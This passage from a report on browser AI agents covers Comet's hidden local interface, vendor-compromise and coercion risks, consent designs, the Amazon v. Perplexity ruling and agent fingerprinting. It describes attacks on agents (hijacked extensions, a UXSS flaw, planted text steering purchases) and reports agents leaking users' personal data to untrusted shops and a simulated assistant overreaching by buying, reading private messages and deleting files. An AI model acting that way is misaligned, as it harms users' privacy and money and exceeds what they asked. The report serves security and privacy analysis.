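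Perplexity rejected the report as "fake security research". Its spokesperson told Help Net Security that users set up local MCP tools themselves, specify the command to run and confirm any further command. SquareX replied that it had not installed any such tool or given additional consent. It added, in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, that the ransomware ran as soon as Comet reopened.

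The companies also disagreed about SquareX's warning before publication. SquareX said it reported the problem on 4 November and got no reply. Perplexity said SquareX sent a link to a document that Perplexity could not open and then ignored a request for access, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*.

After SquareX published its report on 19 November, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. SquareX's demonstration then produced a message that local MCP was not enabled. Perplexity confirmed the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". SquareX welcomed the fix and said that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack before the update.

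Both accounts of consent may be accurate. Perplexity described what happens when a user sets up a tool as intended, whereas SquareX says it reached the interface without that setup. If so, the prompts existed but the built-in extension could bypass them. Perplexity's objection to the demonstration is stronger, because anyone who can install extensions by hand on a victim's computer already has a good deal of control. SquareX acknowledged that a real attacker would first have to hijack an extension through a flaw on Perplexity's website or an intercepted connection, or else get into Perplexity's systems.

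None of this addresses the complaint about disclosure. A user who read the documentation and checked the extension list would not have learned that a hidden component could start programs on the computer. Comet therefore failed the disclosure test for an important capability, though it was not a trojan, since nobody has shown that Perplexity meant harm.

An outside specialist quoted in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* said that built-in extensions are not inherently a problem and that many browsers based on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, use them, but that nobody should be able to replace one through the extension settings. SquareX wanted developers of AI browsers to publish all their interfaces, accept outside audits and let users disable built-in extensions. It had found no similar interface in the other AI browsers it examined, according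 to SecurityBrief's *Hidden API in Comet AI browser exposes users to device takeovers* (2025).

Anthropic faced a related complaint in April 2026. In That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, the privacy researcher Hanff described finding a file that Anthropic had installed without notice or permission. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs spyware on macOS* (2026) explains that the Claude desktop app placed such files in the folders of several browsers, including some not on the computer. Each file specifies which local program a browser should start when an extension requests it.

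A file of this kind collects no data by itself, so calling it "spyware" overstates the evidence. But the Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition also covers changes to a computer's security made without the user's consent, so Hanff's objection to the lack of notice is reasonable.

### One company, many browsers

Even if a vendor is honest and fully discloses what its extension does, users are still at risk from anyone who takes over the vendor's systems. Mindgard argued that a vendor becomes a high-value target when its extension has broad powers and takes commands from a remote server. Users then have to trust the vendor's internal security, incident response and resistance to coercion. Manus's extension had 300,000 users in May 2026. An attacker targeting them individually would have to deceive each person or infect each computer, but an attacker who controlled Manus's servers could perhaps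 reach any user whose browser was running.

SquareX made the same argument about Perplexity and thought a website flaw, a phished employee or a malicious insider might be enough. Perplexity replied that phishing would matter only if the phished employee had access to Comet's production systems, and that every technology company faces this risk. It added that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards.

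This is a fair point about the likelihood of a breach, but the consequences are different. A breach at an online shop exposes the shop's customer data, whereas a breach at a browser-agent vendor could let the intruder use customers' accounts at many other companies. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divides the system into two main trust zones: the user's computer, which holds cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hold the chat and agent sessions. The control channel runs between them, so a failure on the servers can reach the user's computer.

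*One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*, by Pedhapati and sudi, reports a website flaw of the kind SquareX had in mind. A weakness on a single Perplexity subdomain let outsiders direct the Comet agent. Pedhapati and sudi tried to extend this control to the computer itself and failed. Perplexity fixed the flaw within 24 hours and paid a $6,000 reward.

On 11 March 2026, attackers struck the medical technology company Stryker. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, they probably got into the console Stryker used to manage employees' devices, and reportedly reset the devices with its ordinary remote-wipe function. They needed no special malware to erase the data. A week later CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged other organisations to better secure their management systems. A browser-agent vendor's servers reach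 unrelated customers, not just the devices of one company as Stryker's console did.

A government could also use the vendor's access without breaking in, by forcing the vendor to cooperate. In its guide *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against government surveillance, warns developers that officials may try to make them put surveillance software into their own products. The ACLU expects more such attempts as companies encrypt more of their users' data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ACLU Warns on Forced Malicious Software Updates*. Earlier, during Apple's legal dispute with the FBI, the ACLU gave the hypothetical example of a court forcing Google to send someone a browser update that passed their passwords to the FBI. No order of this kind against a browser-agent vendor appears to be public.

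Browser agents could make such an order easier to carry out. In *Protecting Software Updates*, dkg explains that the guide is meant to help developers keep their update channels trustworthy even under government pressure. One common idea is to publish a record of every release, so that a special version for one person would stand out. This would work poorly for an agent's commands, which are supposed to differ from person to person. A vendor ordered to copy somebody's inbox might only need to send a few more commands of the usual kind, without changing the extension.

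Government decisions have already forced Manus to act on its users' accounts, though in a much milder way. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus attributed its deletion of data in August to regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions and said there had been no security incident. Affected users lost access to their accounts for two days. They could back up their data beforehand and restore it later, but they could not refuse the deletion.

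Vendors can reduce the concentration of risk by limiting what their servers can control. Mindgard recommends separate connections to individual services, with limited and temporary permissions, instead of control over the whole browser. It also suggests running the agent in an isolated browser, so that an intruder would have access to fewer logged-in accounts. Checks in the extension's code, such as Comet's list of forbidden addresses, also help because they can block a command even when it comes from the vendor's own server.

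Such checks protect users only if the update channel is secure. Comet's extensions update from Perplexity's own servers, so an intruder there might be able to remove the checks as well as send commands. Perplexity may well keep its update and command systems separate, but outsiders can't confirm this. With Manus's or Anthropic's extension, the intruder would also have to get the new version past Google's review, although the malicious extensions Unit 42 found show that this review can fail.

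## What the user consents to

A legitimate browser agent differs from a trojan mainly because it honestly discloses what it does and the user can control it. Both differences depend on what the user has agreed to. Consent is the user's advance agreement to let an agent see or do certain things. It is informed if the user understands what the agent will see and do, and specific if it covers particular sites, data or actions. It is limited in time if it expires automatically, and revocable if the user can withdraw it and thereby end the agent's access.

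In the kettle errand, the user could meet all four conditions by letting the agent read one shop's order pages until it found the number, knowing that the pages would go to the vendor's servers. Products on sale usually request broader consent, and they do so at several stages.

Installing an extension gives it technical powers that last until the user removes it. Authorising a session lets the agent use those powers for one task or conversation. Allowing a site sets where the agent may work, and a standing rule covers future cases, for instance by letting the agent act on that site without asking again. Agreement at one stage is weak evidence of agreement at another, so a user who installed an extension in March has not obviously agreed to let an agent open their inbox in June.

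### What each product asks for

Manus asks for the user's consent at the first two stages, through Chrome's list of permissions and its own session prompt. Mindgard found no way in version 0.0.37 to restrict what the agent did after that. In its May 2026 Chrome Web Store listing, Manus declares that the extension handles web history, user activity and website content, which together cover most of what people do in a browser.

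Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude proposes a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes. Claude must ask again before using a site not on the list. In Auto mode, the side panel's default, a safety check screens every action and Claude asks the user only when needed. In Skip mode, Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions.

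When Claude requests permission on a site, the user can allow one action or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Even with this standing approval, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The extension's settings list the sites with standing approval, and the user can revoke each site's approval separately.

Gemini in Chrome needs no separate installation, but a setting called "Let Gemini browse for you" turns its agent functions on or off. When Google launched auto browse in January 2026, Gemini simply confirmed that the task had started and opened a tab, according to 9to5Google (2026). By July, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* included a step in which the user reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task". Google had not mentioned this step in April.

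The plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding, but Google warns that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. Gemini also needs permission for each site where it signs in with a saved password. It doesn't receive the password, and the user can withdraw the permission.

| | Manus | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing or switching on | Chrome's list of permissions | Chrome's list of permissions | A setting in Chrome |
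| Starting a task | One authorisation for the whole conversation | A plan naming the sites, in Manual mode | A plan to review, with sites chosen by Gemini |
| Allowing a site | No separate choice in version 0.0.37 | One action or all actions | Sign-in permission, and confirmation for highly sensitive financial or health sites |
| Standing rule | None in version 0.0.37 | "Always allow actions on this site" | Saved permission to sign in |
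| Withdrawing consent | Close the tab or remove the extension | Revoke a site in the settings | Delete a sign-in permission or switch auto browse off |

Vendors also use these agreements to place responsibility on the user. Google tells users they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Anthropic also holds users responsible for purchases, although its permissions guide lists purchases among the things Claude may never do.

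The guide is also inconsistent about Skip mode. Anthropic says that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to enter potentially sensitive information, but it describes Skip mode as one in which Claude never pauses to ask. Even a user who read the whole guide could not be sure what Skip mode permits.

### The argument that this consent is inadequate

Mindgard argues that Manus's prompts do not give users enough information or control. The debugger permission requested at installation sounds like something for programmers. While the agent is working, Chrome displays a small notice that a tab is being debugged. Mindgard doubts that most users would realize from this notice that an agent can read and act on everything in the tab.

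According to Mindgard, the session prompt does not explain what the agent is about to do, on which sites or with which powers. If a user approved a search for hotel prices and mentioned an unpaid bill an hour later in the same conversation, the original approval would also cover whatever the agent did about the bill. Mindgard concludes that such an approval no longer distinguishes between delegating a particular job and letting the agent impersonate the user everywhere.

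Mindgard based its complaint about the session prompt on what it saw on screen in one early version of one product. Its claim about users' understanding is plausible, but it did not test any users. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. It reports interviews with 15 people in China who already used such agents, 11 of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. Many still had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared, and the interviewers linked this to their not having read the privacy policies.

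Some participants also overestimated what the agents could collect, wrongly believing that it included internal company files on their laptops. The sample was small, almost entirely male and unusually well educated, so it can't show how common these misunderstandings are. But the study suggests that experience with agents is not enough to make consent informed.

Mindgard wants Chrome to show a stronger warning before installation, like the one for websites with invalid security certificates. This might work, since earlier studies found that most people heed browser security warnings. But most people who see those warnings have no special reason to visit a dangerous site. Someone installing an agent wants it to control the browser, so they may click through a warning that it can.

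### Permission for one site at a time

Mindgard itself recommends narrower permissions, which address much of this criticism. Claude's Manual mode partly provides them, because the plan lists the sites and describes the approach. In the kettle errand, the user would approve the shop, and Claude would have to ask before opening the user's email to look for a receipt.

Permission for a single site can still cover very different actions. On a webmail site, for example, it can cover both reading a delivery notice and sending a message to an employer. Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions across a site with standing approval. This approval also outlasts the errand it was granted for, so the user has to remember to revoke it.

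Most users may not see the plan, since Anthropic describes it only as part of Manual mode and the side panel starts in Auto. In Auto, the user has in effect agreed to let an automatic check make most of the decisions. The check saves a lot of clicking and may catch attacks that a tired user would miss. But the user doesn't know in advance which sites the task will involve, so the consent is less specific. Anthropic suggests switching to Manual for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

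Site permissions also don't cover what the agent may collect on a page it is allowed to open. Zhang and colleagues built an add-on that uses a small model on the user's computer to find private information on the page and can mask it before the agent reads it. The add-on protects less sensitive details by default and offers the user a choice in a side panel. If the information is highly sensitive, it pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access.

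In a laboratory study with 14 users, the add-on reduced perceived privacy risk without increasing mental effort. However, its detection accuracy averaged 75.4%, so users can't rely on it to catch everything.

### What the vendor receives

A user who accepts a prompt to "allow control" also agrees to send page content to the vendor, as text, screenshots or both, although the wording draws attention to clicking and typing. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that reads a page's underlying code may also collect details that never appear on the screen. In that case, the user cannot tell from the visible page what the agent is sharing.

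Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. They tested ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase Director, Comet, Amazon Nova Act, Browser Use, Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome). They made 15 measurements and found 30 vulnerabilities, counting only risks that a person would not have faced when using the underlying browser directly.

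Seven of the 30 findings are that an agent worked only with a model running off the user's device, so page content had to go to a company's servers. Of the eight agents, only Browser Use also supported models on the user's own computer. Using a remote model is a design choice rather than a programming mistake, and it's a little misleading to count it alongside an outdated browser. But it matters for consent, because once the data has left the device, users have little control over how the company stores it or whether it trains other models on it.

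The remaining 23 findings were spread unevenly. Director had seven vulnerabilities in all and Browser Use had five, while Comet, Project Mariner and Claude for Chrome each had two, including the remote model.

Ukani and colleagues tested what personal information agents passed on to websites. They gave each agent an invented user called Sarah, with an email address, a home town and a password, and asked it to find the cheapest shoes. The starting page linked to shops on other sites, which Sarah had not mentioned and had no reason to trust. One version of a shop's page showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal details. Another hid the price until the visitor supplied them.

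Claude Computer Use and Director gave away Sarah's email address, postcode, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was already visible. Director also entered a credit card number. Claude for Chrome shared only her age and postcode, and only when the page did not show the price. In one case, ChatGPT Agent worked out a postcode from its IP address and sent it to the shop.

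Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reported that three agents leaked data when the details were optional and "another three" when the page required them. The two groups overlap, and the paper names only four agents, not six.

Sarah had told the agents these details in an earlier chat or another part of the product. She had consented to the agent knowing them, perhaps so that it could fill in a form later, but it gave them to a shop she had never heard of. Agents also answered consent requests on the user's behalf. Four of the eight accepted all cookies in at least one test, although the banner made refusing just as easy. Project Mariner asked the user, while Comet blocked the banner.

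The vendors disagreed about how serious the findings were. Perplexity fixed Comet's failure to warn about known phishing sites. Google gave the same problem in Project Mariner its second-highest priority, but OpenAI dismissed it in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic asked for more information about the leaks of personal data. The tests date from 2025, and the products may have changed since.

### Do rules written in advance help?

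Users who don't want to approve every click could instead write their own rules once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 4 and 5 August 2026. The participants were adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Yan received 121 complete submissions and kept 113 after applying preregistered exclusion rules.

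Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, with no attacker involved. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking the airport ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

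One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
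|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who used their own rules blocked the least overreach by the agent. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, and this difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was not reliable after the correction. Using rules led to fewer prompts than approving each action, but did not reliably save time.

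The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case. Every attempt to read it was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

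An action that the user approves is arguably not overreach. All 31 people in this group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many of them probably thought it was a good idea. Yan's measure compares actions with the original request and doesn't show that they did harm. But participants had given their views on some of the same actions beforehand, and they approved 24 of the 56 that they had said should never happen and later saw in a prompt. A change of mind explains some of these approvals, though habit or the wording of the prompt may explain others.

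Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about real agents. No real money or messages were at stake, and the session, including the questions before and after the simulated day, took about 11 minutes on average. The four broad categories gave people little chance to write a precise rule, such as a $20 spending limit. The third group saw prompts only for actions that their own rules had left open, so its higher approval rate is not directly comparable with the other groups' rates. Yan later added people to this group alone, but the results were similar without them.

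Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, though the protection differed. A vendor could therefore add user-written rules, see that customers were satisfied and not notice that the agent was doing more than those customers had requested. Rules that settle a decision in advance might still work well, particularly if they cover a named recipient or a fixed amount. Yan suggests that the software could learn such rules from repeated approvals and ask the user to confirm them.

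### Dots and standing consent

These forms of consent all depend on the user having started a task. OpenAI's dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, keep working between conversations and can start a task without a new request. OpenAI announced them in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December. A dot has its own computer and works across the accounts its user connects. Its browser runs on OpenAI's machines, so it resembles Manus's cloud browser more than a browser extension.

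Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new dot could use nothing outside its own computer and requested each tool when a task required it. Voorhees found these requests natural, not annoying. Requesting permissions this way is better than listing them all at installation, because the user can see why the dot is requesting each one. However, permissions can still accumulate, and a dot with access to email, a calendar and a shopping account can combine them in ways the user did not consider when approving each one.

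OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot detects the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This approval is specific and comes at a sensible moment. But the dot must already have a record of the purchase and have checked the current price, and the user agreed to that only in general terms, perhaps weeks earlier.

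A login can also last longer than the task the user approved it for. Since 2 December, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords after the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a dot stays signed in until the site's session expires or the user clears the cookies. With the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password, but it can still use the account. A user who approves a login in December for a refund might leave the dot with access to the same shop in January.

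Users decide what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules for the user's preferences and a separate check before a dot acts. Pausing should stop new work, though it may not end sessions already open on websites.

The condition that consent be specific is hard to meet with dots, because they are useful partly for finding things the user did not think of. A rule that requires approval for anything new would remove much of that benefit, while a broad rule would leave the user unsure what it covers. Yan's participants mostly avoided that choice by selecting "ask". If dot users do the same with Custom Rules, most of their protection will come from the dot's ordinary prompts, which will arrive when the user may be thinking about something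 else.

Time limits would be easier to add. A user could allow a dot to watch for refunds on one purchase until the shop's price-match period ends, when the dot's login would also expire. For open-ended work such as managing a calendar, the vendor could ask the user to renew the permission every few months and list what the dot had used it for, so that the user has some evidence for the decision.

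### People who agreed to nothing

An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what other people wrote, such as a friend's description of an illness or a colleague's complaint about their manager. The user has at least clicked a button to agree, but the friend and the colleague do not know that the agent exists, so they cannot give informed or specific consent, or revoke it.

Vendors recognise that browser agents can expose other people's information, but mostly leave it to the user to prevent this. Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots can include other people's private information, and strongly advises against using Claude on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice rules out nearly every email account, calendar and social network. Yet Manus suggests Gmail and Google Calendar in its store listing as places for its agent to work, and drafting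 email replies is one of Anthropic's own examples for Claude.

Email has never been completely private from software. Mail providers scan messages for spam, and recipients can forward them or let an assistant read them. Requiring every sender to approve every tool would make email unusable. Ukani and colleagues mention a more practical standard called contextual integrity, under which information should move only in ways that suit the setting where it was shared. A patient's medical history may go to a doctor but not into a calendar invitation for colleagues.

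By this standard, an agent that adds a dinner from a friend's message to the user's calendar is probably doing what the friend would expect. The friend would have more reason to object if the agent copied the details of an illness into a form on another site, or if the vendor kept a screenshot of the whole message. Google warns that Gemini may use data from connected services such as Google Workspace and share information with the sites it visits. Google asks the user to manage the settings that control this, although some of the information may concern other people.

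In Yan's experiment, 17 of the 23 people in the rules group who saw a request to read private messages approved it, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action. The messages were imaginary, so this is weak evidence about how people would treat real friends. But it shows why the user's approval cannot be the only protection for correspondents. Masking names and health details before a page leaves the computer, or having the vendor delete screenshots when the task ends, would protect correspondents without any decision by the user.

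## Whether the user or the vendor is acting on a website

The company that runs a website also has an interest in what an agent does there, and the user cannot consent on its behalf. When an agent shops in a logged-in account, there are three permissions to consider:

- the user's permission to the agent, such as a request to buy coffee filters
- the website's permission to the user, which comes with the account and its terms of use
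- the website's permission to the vendor, which the website may never have given or may have refused outright.

In the kettle errand, the user had permission to see the order page and gave the agent permission to open it, but the shop had no agreement with the vendor. If the user is acting on the site, the agent is a tool like a screen reader, and the shop's permission to the user is probably enough. If the vendor is acting, it is accessing the shop's computers with a customer's login, and the shop may object even though the customer doesn't.

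### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the agent its own user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Such a string would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

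Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued on 4 November. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threat bullying.

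Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or beyond what Amazon had authorised, and obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided, against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity, whether or not users had given Perplexity's agent permission.

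Chesney also rejected Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity appealed the next day. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that by 17 March two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the order. Comet could keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

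At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law much older than AI agents (Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). On 4 August the court lifted the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent.

### How the court reasoned from the screenshots

*9th Circuit reverses injunction*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the court's description of Comet's agent, which the court called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court added that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions. Zenity documented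 the same route between the browser and the servers, but with Comet also sending a text outline of the page.

The description could support either side. Perplexity's servers received images from inside Amazon accounts and chose what to do there, which resembles acting on the site. But the court focused on which computer communicated with Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanged data with Amazon's servers.

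The court understood "access" to mean entering a computer system, so it decided that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by themselves count as access. It also rejected the argument that Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers, because the user entered them with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to a person, and a tool is not a person "however advanced" it is.

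Amazon's best precedent was the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a website could withdraw a third party's access even though users had voluntarily shared their logins. The 2026 panel distinguished that case because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The panel found Comet closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet does more than that extension did, but both leave contact with the website to the user's browser.

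The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon's site illegally, its customers might be committing a crime by helping. The court was not persuaded that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. Cooley reports that the court found the evidence weak and abstract, such as the risk that the agent would miss the best price.

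### The case for each side

Amazon's case against Perplexity rests on who controls the shopping. Its lawyer argued at the hearing that if somebody cuts the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer halfway through an order for a 12-pack, the shopping stops, whereas it should continue if the user alone were accessing Amazon. Educated Guesswork's technical commentary, *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, transcribes this argument. The user asks for the 12-pack, but Perplexity's model chooses the search terms, the product and which buttons to click.

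Amazon also has a legitimate interest in knowing when a program is using a customer's account. In its complaint, it pointed out that criminals could hijack Comet's agent and steal customers' data. A hijacking is harder to investigate if the shop cannot tell which orders came from agents.

Perplexity argues that customers are entitled to help. It described Comet as the user's own assistant and said login details stay on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity, joined by Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The court said EFF had described the system most clearly.

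Educated Guesswork adds that Amazon's reasoning would apply well beyond AI. A website could forbid ad blockers in its terms and then sue the maker of any browser that has one built in. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because an agent can ignore the sponsored products Amazon shows shoppers. Amazon has tested its own feature, "Buy For Me", that buys products from other companies' websites, as PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes.

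The argument about cutting the connection is weaker than it sounds. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could run a less powerful model on the user's computer. The agent would then keep shopping without a connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would probably object just as much.

But the same point weakens the court's reasoning. A vendor could send its own commands, unrelated to anything the user requested, and the traffic would still come from the user's browser. Most people would say this vendor was using the browser as a relay, though Educated Guesswork does not accuse Perplexity of doing so. The court's conclusion is sensible for an ordinary Comet errand, but the user's request for the item is a better reason for it than the fact that the user's computer sent the traffic.

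### What remains undecided

The court decided only what "access" means under two laws, based on the evidence so far, and said it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Such terms can be effective. Ropes & Gray cites an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, had not broken the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

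If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, but Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on the same post whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Lawsuits against individual users seem unlikely, but Amazon might close their accounts. Google and Anthropic already hold users responsible for their agents' purchases, so both the agent's vendor and the website could hold a user responsible.

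The ruling also gives less protection to agents that run in a vendor's cloud. When Manus's cloud browser opens a shop's website, Manus's machines contact the shop directly, which Perplexity's servers did not do. Wilson Sonsini advises vendors to avoid such connections. This incentive is awkward for security, because an agent that runs in the user's everyday browser carries less legal risk for the vendor but can reach every account open there.

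### The dispute after August 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers work (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove this, the result could change, because the August ruling depended on the court's understanding of how those servers work.

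Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords. Constantin observes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law against both companies.

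An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that lists restaurants and takes orders in its own name, but less so when customers are logged in to their own accounts and want an agent to click through the site for them.

### Unrequested visits and deceived agents

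The court considered an agent carrying out a user's request, but OpenAI's dots can start work without a new request. Suppose a similar agent runs in the user's own browser and orders coffee filters overnight. If the user told it to reorder them every two months, this resembles a standing order at a bank, and it is natural to say the user bought them.

If the agent decided that the user needed filters and picked the shop, the user's part is much smaller. The browser still contacts the shop, so the user is the one accessing it if only the route of the traffic counts. But the user did not direct that visit, and the court described the Assistant as depending on direction from the user. Cooley reports that the court left room for a different result when an agent has more autonomy. Goldman warns that vendors may become responsible at some "undefined and currently invisible line".

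A different problem arises when an agent is deceived. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest filters, and text planted in a product listing might persuade the agent to buy an expensive coffee machine instead. The user intended to visit Amazon, but neither the user nor the vendor wanted the purchase. Under the court's reasoning, the user still accessed Amazon. The user probably would not be criminally liable, because the CFAA requires intent, but that does not settle who should pay.

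The person who planted the text may be the best candidate for legal blame. Under the California law, the court focused on the person "accessing or causing the access", which might include an attacker who steers another person's agent, though no such attacker was before the court. The vendor's liability would more naturally depend on whether it took reasonable care against a known type of attack, a tort law question that the court left open.

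### Telling an agent from its user

A website can treat agents differently only if it can recognise them. Amazon complained that Comet falsely identifies itself as Chrome. Educated Guesswork replies that browsers have long used other browsers' names, because some sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own user-agent string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string.

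Other clues are not much more reliable, because an agent in the user's browser has the same cookies and internet address as the user, and some agents can solve CAPTCHAs. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) therefore tested whether websites could recognise agents by their browser and behavioural fingerprints. A browser fingerprint combines details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, while a behavioural fingerprint records how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

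The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Each of seven agents completed 1,000 trials, and 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The researchers then trained a program to identify whether each visit came from a person or an agent, and which agent it was. They tested the program on the fifth of the data they had held back.

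They measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82. Behaviour alone scored 0.9994, and the two together scored 1. Typing was one of the most useful clues:

| Agent | Where its browser ran | How it entered text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Cloud | Pasted it with a keyboard shortcut |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Test computer | Pasted it without the keyboard |
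| Comet | Test computer | Pasted it without the keyboard |
| Claude for Chrome | Test computer | Filled the field directly, or typed when told to |
| Manus | Cloud | Typed, with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys |
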